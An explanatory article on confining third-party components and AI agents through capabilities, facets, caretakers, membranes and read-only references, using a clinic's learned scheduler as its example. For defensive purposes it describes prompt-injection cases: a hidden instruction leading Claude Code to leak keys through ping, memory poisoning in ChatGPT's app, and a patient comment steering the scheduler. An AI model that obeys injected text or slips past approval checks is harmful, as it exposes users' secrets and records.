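# Limiting what a third-party AI component can change in shared state

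## What does it mean to limit what a component can change?

In software, a component is a piece of code that a larger system calls to do part of its work. This section concerns components that the system's owner did not write or cannot inspect, such as a plug-in, a tool on someone else's server, or a learned model, whose behaviour comes from training rather than from readable code. Such components often work on shared state, which is data that several parts of a system read and rely on, and that at least one of them can change. To limit a component is to arrange the system so that the component cannot make certain changes to that data, whatever it does. Much of the vocabulary comes from operating-system research of the 1960s and 1970s, when the concern was a program borrowed from a colleague. It also applies to AI agents, which are models that act by requesting operations from tools.

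The example throughout is a small clinic. Its one shared record holds 40 appointments, the clinicians' notes, the booking rules and a log of changes. Each appointment pairs a patient with one of 16 time slots, and a slot can hold up to three appointments because the clinic has three consulting rooms. The booking rules also list who may change what. The clinic has bought a learned scheduler and wants it to move appointments between slots when somebody cancels or runs late, and to change nothing else.

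### Handing over the whole record

The quickest way to connect the scheduler is to add one line of code to the booking program that calls the scheduler and passes it the record. In most programming languages, this gives the scheduler a reference through which it can use every operation the record offers. Miller (2006) wrote in *Robust Composition*, a dissertation on combining programs that may be malicious, that a plain reference gives "unconditional, full, and perpetual access".

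Full access lets the scheduler move appointment 12 from slot 3 to slot 9, but also delete it, rewrite a note about a drug allergy, or erase the log entries that would show either change. The scheduler can also edit the booking rules, which list who may change what, so it can restore any permission the clinic later takes away. Perpetual access lets it keep the reference after the call returns and use it next week. All of this is possible without a bug or a break-in.

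A reference of this kind is a capability if no program can forge one. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, the 1975 tutorial whose design rules Miller called the field's yardstick, defined a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its presenter's right to the object it names. So a capability both names an object and gives the right to use it. (AI researchers also use the word for a model's skill, which is a different thing altogether.)

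Many systems never pass a capability. The clinic might start the scheduler under the receptionist's account, and the scheduler could then open the record by name, along with everything else the receptionist can open. Power that a program has merely because of whose account it runs under is called ambient authority. Miller and Shapiro illustrate it in *Paradigm Regained* with the card game Solitaire. The game needs to draw in its window, receive clicks and perhaps save a game, yet on the usual operating systems it could, without breaking any of the system's rules, search the player's email and sell what it found.

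Miller and Shapiro traced the excess to the way programs learn which object to work on. The Unix command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` copies a file, but `cp` receives only two strings. To turn them into files, it must be able to open any file the user might name, so even the minimum access it needs covers the user's whole file system. The command `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` makes the same copy, but the shell opens both files first and passes `cat` one handle for reading and one for writing. `cat` needs only those two handles, although in practice Unix still gives it the user's full permissions. Similarly, the clinic's scheduler needs access to the record if it receives the text "appointment 12" and has to look it up, but not if it receives a handle to that one slot field.

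Whichever option the clinic chooses, it needs a monitor, which is trusted code that every request must pass through and that allows or refuses each one. The clinic's monitor would receive "move appointment 12 to slot 9", check the rules, and either make the change or refuse it. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object. It also calls for caution about reusing earlier answers. If the clinic withdraws the scheduler's right at noon, a monitor that reuses its morning answer will still allow the scheduler's changes that afternoon.

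The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for the limit to hold. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, other companies and several universities, includes the operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the monitor and the policy in the trusted base, but not the model. The policy is data. In the clinic, it is part of the booking rules, which are stored in the same record that the scheduler works on, so a scheduler with write access to the rules can change part of its own trusted base.

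A good reason to keep the trusted base small is that normal use won't reveal a mistake that opens an unwanted path, because, as Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out, normal use does not try that path. For example, a clinic can't tell from a year of correctly moved appointments whether its scheduler could have edited a note.

### Permission and authority

Suppose the clinic gets all this right, so the monitor lets the scheduler write the 40 slot fields, accepts a short reason with each move, and refuses everything else. Can the scheduler edit the notes?

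The scheduler can't change a patient's notes directly. But the clinic also runs a letter program, which its own staff wrote and which it trusts. Whenever an appointment moves, the letter program adds a line to the patient's notes that includes the scheduler's reason. The scheduler can therefore put any sentence into any patient's notes by moving that patient's appointment and giving the sentence as its reason, and the only changes visible to the monitor are legitimate moves.

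Miller distinguishes permission from authority. A permission is an operation that a component may perform directly. Authority is every effect that the component can cause, directly or through other parts that act on what it does. In Miller's example, Bob may not write to a password file, but Alice may, and she writes whatever Bob asks her to. Bob therefore has the authority to write to the file without the permission. His authority depends partly on the permissions (Alice may write to the file, and Bob may talk to Alice) and partly on how Alice behaves. The clinic can limit the scheduler's authority by changing only how the letter program behaves. If that program ignores the reason and writes only "moved from slot 3 to slot 9", the scheduler keeps the same permissions but can affect the notes only through its choice of slot numbers.

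It follows that nobody can read authority off a list of permissions. Miller set out what one can calculate instead. Checking current permissions is trivial but unsafe, because the check misses helpers like Alice. The authority that a component will actually come to have (call it EA) is intractable, since it depends on what all the programs involved will do. That leaves two upper bounds. One, TA, uses only the layout of permissions and assumes that any program may pass on anything it can. The other, BA, also takes into account the known behaviour of some programs. They nest:

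EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA

Any effect outside either bound is also outside EA, so both TA and BA can reliably rule effects out. They differ in how often they include effects that are outside EA. In the clinic example, TA has to include the scheduler writing anything in the notes, because the letter program can. Under BA, computed after somebody has read the improved letter program, only the fixed sentence can appear. But BA depends on how the letter program behaves, so that program becomes part of the trusted base. If a later version copies the reason again, the bound fails even though no permission has changed.

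Miller's analysis leaves out covert channels, which carry signals through side effects such as timing. It defines its terms in prose, but *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of permission, authority and their bounds for a small object-oriented calculus.

In current agents, permission to run a harmless diagnostic command can include the authority to send out secrets. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which asked for human approval before running many shell commands that could send data to unknown domains. It did not ask before running `ping`, a command that tests whether another computer responds. An attacker hid text in a code file that led the agent to read secret keys and put them in the address it pinged. The address look-up then sent the keys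 to the attacker's server.

### The least that will do the job

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege holds that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (original page reproduced in Levchenko's 2017 lecture slides, *Principles*). They argue that limiting privileges reduces the damage an accident or error can cause, the interactions among privileged programs, and the number of programs to audit when a privilege may have been misused.

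Miller found it unclear whether "privilege" in this principle means permission or authority, and thought the difference enormous. In both versions of the letter program, the scheduler has the same short list of permissions, but in one of them it can write free text into medical notes. Least authority is the more demanding reading, under which a component gets no more power to cause effects than its task needs. Miller stressed that it must still get enough power for the task. A limit that stops the scheduler from moving appointments would be safe but useless. To avoid that trade-off, Miller proposed granting authority with each request, when the task calls for it, instead of granting in advance everything the program might ever need.

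A related principle, fail-safe defaults, affects how the clinic should phrase its rule. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted systems to deny access by default and list what is allowed. The clinic could write "the scheduler may write slot fields" or "the scheduler may not write notes, rules or the log". Today both versions block the same three parts of the record. If the clinic adds prescriptions next year and forgets to update the rule, the scheduler will be able to change them under the second version but not the first.

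### Faults, hostile suppliers and misled models

The scheduler may simply be faulty, for example misreading a date and writing Tuesday's changes over Wednesday's list. Saltzer and Schroeder justified least privilege mainly as a way to limit the damage from such accidents and errors. These faults are not targeted at weaknesses in the monitor, and tests on ordinary days will catch the frequent ones.

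A hostile supplier is a harder case because it can choose when the bad behaviour appears. The scheduler could pass every test and then misbehave only on a certain date or when it processes a certain patient's name. Good trial results are then very weak evidence that the scheduler is safe, so the clinic has to assess what it could do rather than what it has done so far.

Even if the supplier is honest and the tests are sound, data that a learned model reads later can make it misbehave. The scheduler reads the comments patients type when they book. Suppose a patient writes that the scheduling system must give them the first slot every week and record that a doctor approved it. If the model complies, the patient has used the scheduler's permissions to change the record without ever having had access to it. This is called prompt injection, in which text in the data a model reads makes it follow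 someone else's instructions. Anyone who can fill in the comment box is therefore a possible attacker.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a case in which untrusted text caused a lasting change to shared state. ChatGPT's macOS app kept a store of "Memories" about its user, and text in an untrusted document or website got malicious instructions into that store. Every later conversation relied on the store, so one successful injection was enough to make the app send each conversation from then on to the attacker's server, encoded in the address of an invisible image.

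A limit on writes applies whether the component is faulty, hostile or misled. The position paper aims to prevent prohibited actions "regardless of their cause", and it includes misaligned objectives in the model among the possible causes. The clinic's monitor refuses the scheduler's writes to the notes in every case. The cause does affect how robust the monitor must be. A faulty scheduler occasionally sends it a malformed request, whereas a hostile or misled one may send requests designed to break it. The paper compares this with an operating-system kernel, which must safely handle any call that a hostile process makes.

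### Why an instruction is not a limit

The clinic could also add a sentence at the top of the model's input telling the scheduler to move appointments only and never change the notes. Many people's first idea of a limit on a model is an instruction like this.

The clinic's instruction takes effect only if the model follows it. A language model receives the instruction and the patient's comment in a single stream of tokens (words and fragments of words) and computes its output from the whole stream. Training can make the model very likely to follow the instruction. But if the model outputs a request to edit a note, and the scheduler has write access to the whole record, the edit goes through, because no later step checks the request against the instruction.

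Ordinary processors can enforce a separation between data and code. The operating system marks a region of memory as writable or executable, but not both, and the hardware then blocks data from running as code, whatever the data contains. Developers have tried to create a similar separation in language models by putting tags around untrusted text and training models to ignore instructions inside the tags. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, persistent attackers have consistently bypassed this separation, and detectors that look for instructions hidden in data have failed against attackers who adapt to them. The paper conjectures that defences inside the model will always fail in this way. The conjecture is based on repeated failures, not a proof, so a model that provably separates data from instructions remains possible in principle.

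The same paper acknowledges that defences inside the model can substantially reduce successful attacks, and that controls outside it take engineering effort, slow the system down and make it somewhat less useful. Instructions are therefore worth having, because they reduce the number of bad requests that reach the monitor and can include preferences that a monitor could hardly check, such as sparing frail patients a second move in one week. But they can't support the claim that the scheduler is unable to edit notes.

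Having a second model approve the first one's requests does not solve the problem either. The second model is also vulnerable to adversarial text, and no one can prove that it will always decide as intended, because there is no precise specification to prove this against.

One weakness of enforcement is that a monitor can enforce a rule only as written. A rule such as "take no harmful actions" depends on context in ways that formal policy languages cannot capture, and the position paper treats translating such goals into checkable rules as an open research problem. The clinic avoids this problem because a short program can exactly check the rule "write only to these 40 fields."

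### What a limit has to specify

"The scheduler may move appointments" still leaves a good deal open.

- Which places may it change? The set of those places is the component's write scope. Here it should be the 40 slot fields and should exclude the patient fields, even though swapping two patients' names would also rearrange the day.
- Which values may it write? A slot number between 1 and 16, presumably. That alone permits 16⁴⁰ different schedules, about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸, including one that puts all forty patients in slot 1. To rule that one out the clinic needs an invariant, a condition that must remain true of the shared state after every change: no slot holds more than three appointments.
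- How many changes may it make? A scheduler that moves every patient every hour can respect the write scope and the invariant each time and still make the clinic unworkable.
- For how long does the right last? A plain reference never expires. Revocation, which means ending a right that somebody granted earlier, needs a mechanism that the clinic sets up before it hands anything over, for example a wrapper, an object placed in front of the record that forwards only some requests.
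- Who enforces the answers? If it is the scheduler itself, the clinic has made a request. If it is a monitor, the monitor's code and the rules it consults have to lie outside the scheduler's write scope, and in this clinic the rules currently sit in the same record as the appointments.

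## How can a wrapper pass on only part of an object's power?

The clinic's booking program can keep the record, with the booking rules inside it, and give the scheduler a small object that can only move appointments. Programmers call this attenuation, which means passing on a weaker capability than the one held. Whether it works depends on what the small object returns to the scheduler and what other ways to reach the record the programming language allows.

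### Where references come from

In *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (1965), Dennis and Van Horn designed a supervisor for computers that run many people's programs at once. Every computation in their design has a list of capabilities. Each entry points to one object, such as a segment of memory, and records what the computation may do with it, such as only read it or both read and write it. A program picks an entry by its position in the list, so it has no way to refer to an object that isn't there. *Early Capability Architectures*, a chapter of Henry Levy's history of capability-based computers, credits the two with introducing the word "capability".

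A supervisor can grant partial access, such as "read" or "read and write", but only of the kinds its designers thought of. No supervisor has a built-in mark for "may move appointments between slots". Miller's object-capability model, which builds on the 1960s design, doesn't use access marks. A reference always gives full use of the object it points to, so a programmer who wants to grant less writes a second object that does less and passes on a reference to that one.

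In this model an object is some code plus some references to other objects, and objects affect each other only by sending messages along references. (In most languages, sending a message means calling a method.) A message can itself carry references. Miller lists four ways in which one object, say the scheduler, can come to hold a reference to another:

- Initial conditions: the scheduler already holds the reference when the analysis starts.
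- Parenthood: the scheduler creates the other object, and at that moment nothing else refers to it.
- Endowment: the booking program holds the reference, creates the scheduler, and builds the reference into it.
- Introduction: the booking program holds references to both objects and sends the scheduler a message containing one to the other. Return values count as introductions too, because a return is a message back to the caller.

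The scheduler can get a reference only in these four ways. It can create plain data, such as the number 12 or the word "record", but it cannot turn data alone into a reference.

Because every new reference derives from older ones, the clinic can trace authority by drawing its objects as dots and the references as arrows. If nothing connects the scheduler's part of the drawing to the part with the record, no sequence of calls will ever connect them, since no object has references to both parts that it could share. If the two parts connect only through a single object, everything the scheduler can do to the record depends on that object's code, which the clinic can read even though it can't read the scheduler's.

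### A facet that moves appointments

A facet is an object that exposes some of another object's operations. The clinic's facet has one:

```
function makeMover(record):
    return object:
        moveAppointment(id, newSlot):
            if newSlot is not one of 1..16:  refuse
            if record.count(newSlot) >= 3:   refuse
            appt = record.find(id)
            appt.setSlot(newSlot)
            return newSlot
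```

The booking program runs `mover = makeMover(record)` and gives the resulting facet, `mover`, to the scheduler. The variable `record` is part of the facet's private state, and the facet never returns it in response to a message. The scheduler can't delete an appointment, edit a note, or change the booking rules because the facet has no method for any of these, or for anything the clinic adds to the record later. The facet also takes no free-text reason, so the letter program has no text from the scheduler to copy into the notes.

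A facet can be as small as a single function. *Hardened JavaScript*, a programming guide from Agoric, a company that runs smart contracts (programs on a blockchain), gives the example of a counter that keeps its count in a private variable and offers two functions, `incr` and `decr`. A program that passes on only `counter.incr` lets the recipient increase the count but not decrease it.

### A forwarder with an off switch

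The facet narrows what the scheduler can do, but the scheduler can keep it forever. Redell described a remedy in 1974, the caretaker, which is an object that passes on every message until its owner switches it off. Miller gives it in E, a programming language he helped design for this style of work. In the clinic's notation:

```
function makeCaretaker(target):
    enabled = true
    forwarder = object that, on any message (name, args):
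        if not enabled: refuse
        return target.name(args)
    gate = object:
        enable():   enabled = true
        disable():  enabled = false
    return forwarder, gate
```

The booking program runs `mover2, gate = makeCaretaker(mover)`, gives the scheduler `mover2`, and keeps `gate`. On the day the contract ends, it calls `gate.disable()`. The caretaker's few lines of code don't depend on what `moveAppointment` is, so they can wrap any object.

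*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) describes a variant of the wrapper, a forwarder that drops its pointer to the target when the owner revokes access. If the scheduler has passed its forwarder to another program, that program loses access too, because it could reach the target only through the forwarder.

They wrote partly to answer a 2001 paper by Chander, Dean and Mitchell, which called revocation "infeasible" in systems built on unforgeable references. That claim is literally correct, because nobody can reach into the scheduler's memory and remove `mover2`. But after `disable()`, the reference leads to an object that refuses every request, which is all the clinic needs.

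Putting this control in an ordinary object also limits the harm from mistakes in it. An error in the clinic's caretaker exposes only those who rely on it, whereas an error in the platform, as Miller points out, exposes every program that runs there. The caretaker can also reach only what its references reach.

### When the wrapper hands back the real thing

Suppose that a programmer later changes the last line of the facet from `return newSlot` to `return appt`, because the scheduler's display needs to show the length of the appointment as well as its time. The change looks harmless. But an appointment has a method that returns its patient, and a patient has a method that returns the notes, so the scheduler can now do this:

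```
a = mover2.moveAppointment(12, 9)
a.patient().notes().replace("allergic to penicillin", "")
```

The first line is a legitimate move, but it is also an introduction, because the facet passes the scheduler its reference to the real appointment. The second line bypasses the facet. The caretaker doesn't help, because it forwards return values unchanged. Even after the clinic calls `gate.disable()`, the scheduler still holds `a` and can keep rewriting notes. The clinic has broken Miller's condition that a caretaker is safe only if the object behind it does not give its clients direct access to itself or to anything else worth protecting.

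The easiest fix is to change the line back so that the facet returns only plain data. A reviewer can check this in a minute for a facet with one method. It's much harder to check for an interface with sixty methods and several maintainers, any of whom might later change a method to return an object.

A membrane covers that case. It is a caretaker that also wraps every object passing through it, in either direction, and all of its wrappers share one switch. The version below follows Miller's, with one line added for the clinic:

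```
function makeMembrane(target, allowed):
    enabled = true
    function wrap(x):
        if x is plain data: return x
        return object that, on any message (name, args):
            if not enabled:          refuse
            if name not in allowed:  refuse     # added for the clinic
            safeArgs = wrap(each of args)
            return wrap(x.name(safeArgs))
    gate = object:
        disable():  enabled = false
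    return wrap(target), gate
```

The clinic puts this in front of the faulty facet and allows only the names `moveAppointment` and `getSlot`. The same attack now goes as follows.

1. The scheduler calls `moveAppointment(12, 9)` on the outer wrapper. The name is on the list and both arguments are numbers, so the call goes through unchanged.
2. The facet moves the appointment and returns the real appointment object.
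3. Before the scheduler receives anything, `wrap` puts a new forwarder in front of the appointment. The scheduler gets the forwarder.
4. The scheduler calls `getSlot()` on the forwarder and receives 9, which is plain data.
5. The scheduler calls `patient()` on the forwarder. The name isn't on the list, so the forwarder refuses, and the patient object stays inside.
6. When the clinic calls `gate.disable()`, the forwarder from step 3 stops working along with everything else.

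Without the added line, step 5 would have succeeded. The scheduler would have received a wrapped patient, then wrapped notes, and the membrane would have forwarded the edit. A membrane alone guarantees only that all access ends at the same moment. The clinic also needs the filter to narrow the access while it lasts.

Wrapping the arguments matters for a less obvious reason. Suppose the facet also accepts a callback, which is an object that it notifies when the move is complete, and suppose that it does so by calling `callback.done(appt)`. The scheduler supplied the callback, so the real appointment would arrive inside the scheduler's own code as an argument, without any method having returned it. The membrane wrapped the callback on its way in, however, so the facet's call passes through that wrapper, which wraps the appointment before delivering it. (The clinic has to add `done` to the allowed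 names.)

Miller says that the simplified membrane is "not yet practically efficient" and gives no timings, but the code shows why it is slow. Every call makes an extra hop, and every object that crosses needs a new wrapper, so reading the slots of 40 appointments takes 40 new wrappers and 40 forwarded calls. If the scheduler passes a wrapped appointment back in, the membrane wraps the wrapper. Each round trip adds two layers, so after ten round trips a call passes through 21 forwarders.

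Wrapping also makes it harder to tell whether two references point to the same object. The scheduler may fetch appointment 12 twice, get two different wrappers, and treat them as two appointments. If it passes one back, the booking program won't find it in its own list, which contains the original. The usual fix is a pair of tables that record which wrapper belongs to which object, so that each object gets only one wrapper, which is removed when the object is passed back. These tables must not keep discarded objects in memory, and they add to the code that has to be trusted.

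Even a list of plain data is a shared object if both sides can alter it, so the membrane has to copy or wrap it. The list of allowed names also has to be right for every kind of object that might cross. For a single method that can return a slot number, the clinic is better off with the plain facet.

### What the language has to guarantee

These wrappers work only if the scheduler has no way to reach other objects except by calling them, and many languages don't guarantee this. C++ lets a program turn an integer into a pointer, so hostile code can guess the record's address. Miller also excludes Java and Smalltalk, because both have static variables that unconnected code can read and change. Two objects with no reference to each other can trade references through such a variable. Joe-E, a restricted version of Java, prevents this by requiring static variables to be constants that hold only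 unchangeable data.

The language must also keep an object's private fields private, so it cannot allow unrestricted reflection, the ability to inspect a program's own objects while it runs. Finally, it must not offer powerful globals, such as a function for opening files that any code can call by name.

Ordinary Python fails several of these requirements. If a programmer writes `moveAppointment` as a Python function that captures the variable `record`, the expression `moveAppointment.__closure__[0].cell_contents` returns the record itself. Private fields in Python are only a naming convention. Any code can also import the `os` module and search for the file where the clinic stores the record.

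JavaScript comes closer, because programs can't forge references and a function's captured variables are private. But all the code in a program normally shares the same built-in objects and can modify them. If the facet keeps its appointments in a `Map`, JavaScript's standard look-up table, the scheduler can replace the `get` method that all Maps share with a version that first saves a reference to whichever Map it is called on. The next time the facet looks up appointment 12, the scheduler's version runs and gives the scheduler access to the whole table. JavaScript also has powerful globals, such as `fetch`, which sends requests over the network.

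### Hardened JavaScript and Endo

HardenedJS's *Hardened JavaScript*, the home page of a project to add a safer mode to the language, describes three functions that close these gaps. Calling `lockdown()` freezes the shared built-in objects, so the scheduler can no longer replace `get`. Calling `harden(x)` freezes an object together with everything reachable through its properties and prototypes, so that no holder of a shared facet can swap out its methods. A `Compartment` runs code with its own set of globals, which contains the frozen built-ins and whatever the host chooses to add. The clinic needs all three, because `lockdown()` leaves `fetch` and similar functions in the original global scope:

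```
lockdown();
const mover = harden({ moveAppointment(id, newSlot) { /* as above */ } });
const box = new Compartment({ globals: harden({ mover }) });
box.evaluate(schedulerCode);
```

Inside `box`, the scheduler can compute whatever it likes, but its only connection to the clinic is `mover`. (The form shown works in XS, one implementation of the mode. SES, another, still expects the globals as the constructor's first argument.)

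Freezing an object prevents changes to its methods but not to the data they act on. In the project's example, a hardened counter's `inc` function still returns 0, then 1, then 2. A hardened facet can likewise change the record, as it should here, but giving a component a reference that is read-only at every level takes additional work.

According to HardenedJS, the cryptocurrency wallet MetaMask uses the mode to confine third-party plug-ins, Agoric uses it to confine smart contracts, and Moddable uses it to confine programs on embedded devices. This is good evidence that developers can build products this way, but it shows little about how well the mode withstands attack.

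HardenedJS does not stop code from entering an infinite loop and blocking everything else in the same process, so the project recommends separate processes where availability matters. Compartments also have no working clock by default, because code that can measure time precisely may be able to infer secrets from how long other code takes. A scheduler needs to know the time, but the project considers it safe to give timers to one party per process only if the process holds nothing confidential. A clinic's record is highly confidential, so the clinic would have to run the scheduler in a separate process or send it the current time as plain data with each request.

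Endo, an open-source framework that builds on this mode, extends references across processes and networks. Between machines, a very large random number, sent over an encrypted connection, can stand for a capability. Cryptography, instead of the language, then protects the capability against forgery, and anyone who learns the number can use it. Endo also has a background program, called a daemon, that runs guest programs in hardened worker processes. Endo splits access to the daemon into a public facet, where guests make requests, and a private one, where the user must answer them, so a guest cannot approve its own request.

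The same arrangement suits AI agents, and the project has a plan for one. *Create Endo AI Agent Capp*, an entry in Endo's issue tracker by the developer kriskowal, proposes a plug-in that runs in a background worker with no interface of its own. The plug-in would ask the user for a language model's network address and a credential, then relay messages to and from the model. Whenever the model wrote code, the plug-in would turn it into a request to run that code, which the user would see.

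A model misled by prompt injection could still write malicious code under this design, but the code could use only the references available in its compartment. That is a much firmer limit than the user's ability to spot malicious code by reading it. The proposal is still only an outline. The entry's sections on design and security considerations are empty, and it names nobody to do the work. Endo's production use so far has been in conventional plug-ins and smart contracts.

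### How capabilities compare with access lists

Most operating systems and databases work differently. They attach to each resource an access list, which names who may do what with it. Textbooks often present access lists and capabilities as two ways of storing one table, the access matrix. For part of the clinic it might look like this:

| | Slot fields | Notes | Booking rules |
|---|---|---|---|
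| Scheduler | write | none | none |
| Letter program | read | write | none |
| Receptionist | write | read | read |

Permissions can be laid out in a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each object. An access list stores a column, which for the notes says that the letter program may write and the receptionist may read. A capability list stores a row, such as the scheduler's permission to write slot fields. Miller and colleagues argue that the choice between them is more than bookkeeping, because the table shows permissions only at one moment and doesn't show how programs name the things they use or who may change the entries. They call the belief that the two are equivalent the Equivalence Myth, and report that the computer scientist David Wagner agreed to go on record as having believed it.

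With access lists, a program such as `cp` is given names that carry no access rights. A program that works for several parties can therefore end up using one party's rights on a name that another supplied, which is called the confused deputy problem. Capabilities avoid this because each reference includes the right to use the object it refers to.

Access lists also need stable names for the programs they mention. Administrators therefore tend to write them for whole user accounts, and in 2003 Miller and colleagues knew of no access-list system that treated individual processes as separate subjects. That gap has since narrowed, with Android, for example, giving each installed app its own user ID. Still, a capability system can give two runs of the same scheduler different facets, each covering a different doctor's appointments, without registering either run.

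Access lists and capabilities also differ in the power they give to change permissions. The owner of a resource can usually edit its whole access list, whereas the holder of a capability can pass on that one capability. Critics concluded that capabilities must spread out of control, and Karger wrote in 1988 of a "fundamental inability" to confine them. Miller and colleagues answer with the introduction rule, under which the scheduler can give its facet only to a program it already has a reference to. If the scheduler runs in a compartment with no network access and no other references, it cannot give the facet to anyone. They add that KeyKOS, a capability operating system, did confine programs, as Karger acknowledged in the same work, although this sometimes took two calls and returns where another capability system needed one.

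Access lists have an advantage in central auditing. If an inspector asks who can change the notes, the clinic can print the access list for the notes. If a receptionist leaves, an administrator can take one name off the lists. With capabilities, the inspector has to follow references through running programs, and the clinic can revoke only the access that it had already put behind a caretaker. Miller and colleagues accept that access lists are appealing because administrators can list subjects they know and can reason about, such as people.

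Karger and Herbert proposed in 1984 to give a security officer a list of every subject with permission to access a given object. But the officer probably wants to know about authority, and the list shows only permission. Miller notes that it omits anyone who has access through a forwarder, so it becomes less informative the more carefully people use forwarders to limit access. The same thing happens under Unix when one program passes on another's requests, so the officer still has to read code in both capability systems and Unix.

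The case for capabilities has never fully persuaded the security field. Miller (2003), in *Notice of New Thread*, told a mailing list that the Usenix Security conference had rejected *Capability Myths Demolished*. Frantz (2015), in a mailing-list reply also titled *Capability Myths Demolished*, quotes Jerry Leichter, who called the paper a nice piece of work but also a polemic that "cheats a bit". In his view, it answers complaints about capabilities by adding extensions to the model. The charge seems about half right. A caretaker needs only ordinary objects and messages, so it doesn't extend the model. But somebody has to remember to write this extra code, whereas an access list comes with a way to delete entries.

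Retrofitting a capability system is also awkward, because existing programs open files by name and call `fetch` from anywhere, and the system no longer lets them. LavaMoat, a tool that works with Endo, reduces the rewriting. It examines each third-party library, drafts a policy granting the globals and modules the library appears to need, and enforces that policy when the program runs. But the draft is based on what the library's code uses, so if the library was already malicious when LavaMoat examined it, a human reviewer has to notice the suspicious grant.

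Agents raise the same problem. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a post by a security company, says that an agent connected to file, database, email and shell tools holds the power of all four, so an instruction hidden in an email can trigger a shell command. The post proposes adding capabilities to A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, in three phases. Servers first advertise the capabilities they offer, then accept them, and finally require them. In the middle phase, a request without a capability falls back to ambient authority, so an agent misled by an attacker could escape the new limits by omitting the capability. The protection begins only when servers refuse such requests. Even then, the proposal keeps an exception for older services, whose grants can cover everything the service can do.

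## When is read-only access really read-only?

The scheduler has to know which slots are free before it can move anyone, so the clinic must also let it read the appointments. Programmers use "read-only" for at least four arrangements, so the term alone doesn't fully describe that access.

| What the scheduler gets | Who can still change the data | Does the scheduler see later changes? |
|---|---|---|
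| A reference without write methods | Anyone with a fuller reference | Yes, at its next read |
| A frozen object | Nobody | There are none to see |
| A separate copy | The clinic can change the original, and the scheduler its own copy | No |
| An account without write rights | Anyone whose account has them | Yes, at its next query |

Suppose that at 10:05 the receptionist wants to move appointment 12. If the scheduler reads through a read-only reference or account, it will find the change the next time it looks. If it works from a copy made at 10:00, that copy will never show the change. If the clinic has frozen the appointment, nobody can move it, including the receptionist. A read-only reference restricts only its holder, so others can still change the data while the scheduler is working.

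### One level down

The clinic's programmer might try to protect the day's appointments by freezing the list that contains them. In JavaScript:

```
const day = Object.freeze([appt1, appt2, appt3]);  // and 37 more
day.push(extra);     // fails
day[0].slot = 9;     // works
```

When a list holds references to appointments, freezing the list fixes only which references it holds. Each appointment remains as editable as before. This is shallow protection, which covers only an object's own fields. Deep protection also covers everything a program can reach from the object.

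Giving a component a copy of a list can still let it change the original data. `day.slice()`, a common way to copy a list in JavaScript, creates a new list containing the same 40 appointment objects, so editing an appointment through the copy changes the real record.

The `harden` function from Hardened JavaScript would protect the appointments as well as the list, but it would also stop the receptionist from changing them. The clinic's simplest option is again plain data: 40 pairs of numbers, each identifying an appointment and its slot.

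### Sense keys and weak capabilities

Copying a large record every time someone reads it takes a lot of time and memory. The designers of KeyKOS, the capability operating system mentioned earlier, wanted a single reference that would give read-only access to a whole structure, however deep.

KeyKOS calls capabilities "keys". It stores data in 4,096-byte pages and keys in 16-slot nodes. The clinic's record could be a tree whose top node holds keys to nodes for appointments and notes, with pages of text at the bottom.

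KeyKOS already had a "fetch key", which lets its holder take a copy of any key in a node but not replace one. Rajunas, Hardy and colleagues, in *Security in KeyKOS*, explained in 1986 why this was too strong. Given a fetch key to the top node, the scheduler could do the following:

1. Fetch the key to the notes node. The clinic's own programs use this key to edit notes, so it is an ordinary node key with full rights.
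2. Use that key to replace a page of notes with another page.

They therefore added the sense key, which always returns the weakest version of whatever it fetches. It returns a node key as a sense key to the same node, and a page key as a read-only page key. In step 1 the scheduler would now get a sense key to the notes node, and step 2 would fail. The same weakening happens at every further level of the tree.

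EROS, a redesign of KeyKOS, has an equivalent called a weak capability. According to course notes from UNSW's *Advanced Operating Systems* (2002), any capability that a program reads through a weak one itself becomes read-only and weak.

Like a membrane, the rule wraps whatever passes through it, but it needs no list of allowed method names. The kernel, the core of the operating system, implements pages and nodes itself, so its designers know exactly which operations write. In *confinement with endogenous verification*, a mailing-list reply about EROS, Shapiro (2005) explained that every capability the system treats as transitively read-only refers to a type of object that the kernel implements. A capability for sending messages to another program doesn't qualify, which makes sense because that program could respond to any message by storing something.

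The clinic's record is probably a database server, a program that answers messages, so a kernel can't derive a read-only version of it.

Shallow protection is sometimes what people want. Hardy (2008) quotes Jed Donnelley, who described managing a project through a shallow read-only directory. His colleagues could not add or remove entries, but they could write to the items he had chosen to share with write access. Hardy replied that programmers seldom used KeyKOS's shallow read-only key, although it had at least one important use. The clinic might use the same pattern and give the scheduler a frozen list of 40 facets, each able to move one appointment. The scheduler could then rearrange the day without adding or dropping a patient.

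### References that a compiler keeps read-only

A compiler can apply the same weakening rule before a program runs. In 2012 Gordon and colleagues described a dialect of C#, a prototype from Microsoft, in which each reference carries a label stating what its holder may do. Gordon (2020), in *Designing with Static Capabilities and Effects*, sets out the four labels:

- `writable` allows changes.
- `readable` allows reading only, at every depth. Other parts of the program may still hold writable references to the same object.
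- `immutable` means that nobody can ever change the object or anything reachable from it.
- `isolated` marks a reference that is the only way into a group of objects from outside.

Suppose the scheduler's code receives a `readable List<writable Appointment>`. When it gets an appointment from the list, the compiler labels the result `readable`, even though the list's type declares its elements `writable`. A line that assigns a new slot to that appointment then doesn't compile. No checks are needed while the program runs, so the protection doesn't slow it down.

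With these labels, the compiler can also let two threads run in parallel if neither receives a writable reference, because neither can change an object while the other reads it. If a function receives only immutable references and returns a readable one, the compiler can relabel the result `immutable`, because it must either be immutable already or be a new object that nothing else can change. Both steps rely on the same ban on mutable global variables that object capabilities need.

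Pony, a language used in industry, generalised these ideas. Its `box` references are read-only, and its `val` references are immutable. With a `tag` reference, code can check whether two references point to the same object, but it can't read the object's fields.

In Rust, a program can lend out its record as a shared borrow, written `&record`. While that borrow is in use, the compiler normally rejects any write to the record, even by its owner, so the reader's data doesn't change. This protection extends to data nested inside ordinary fields.

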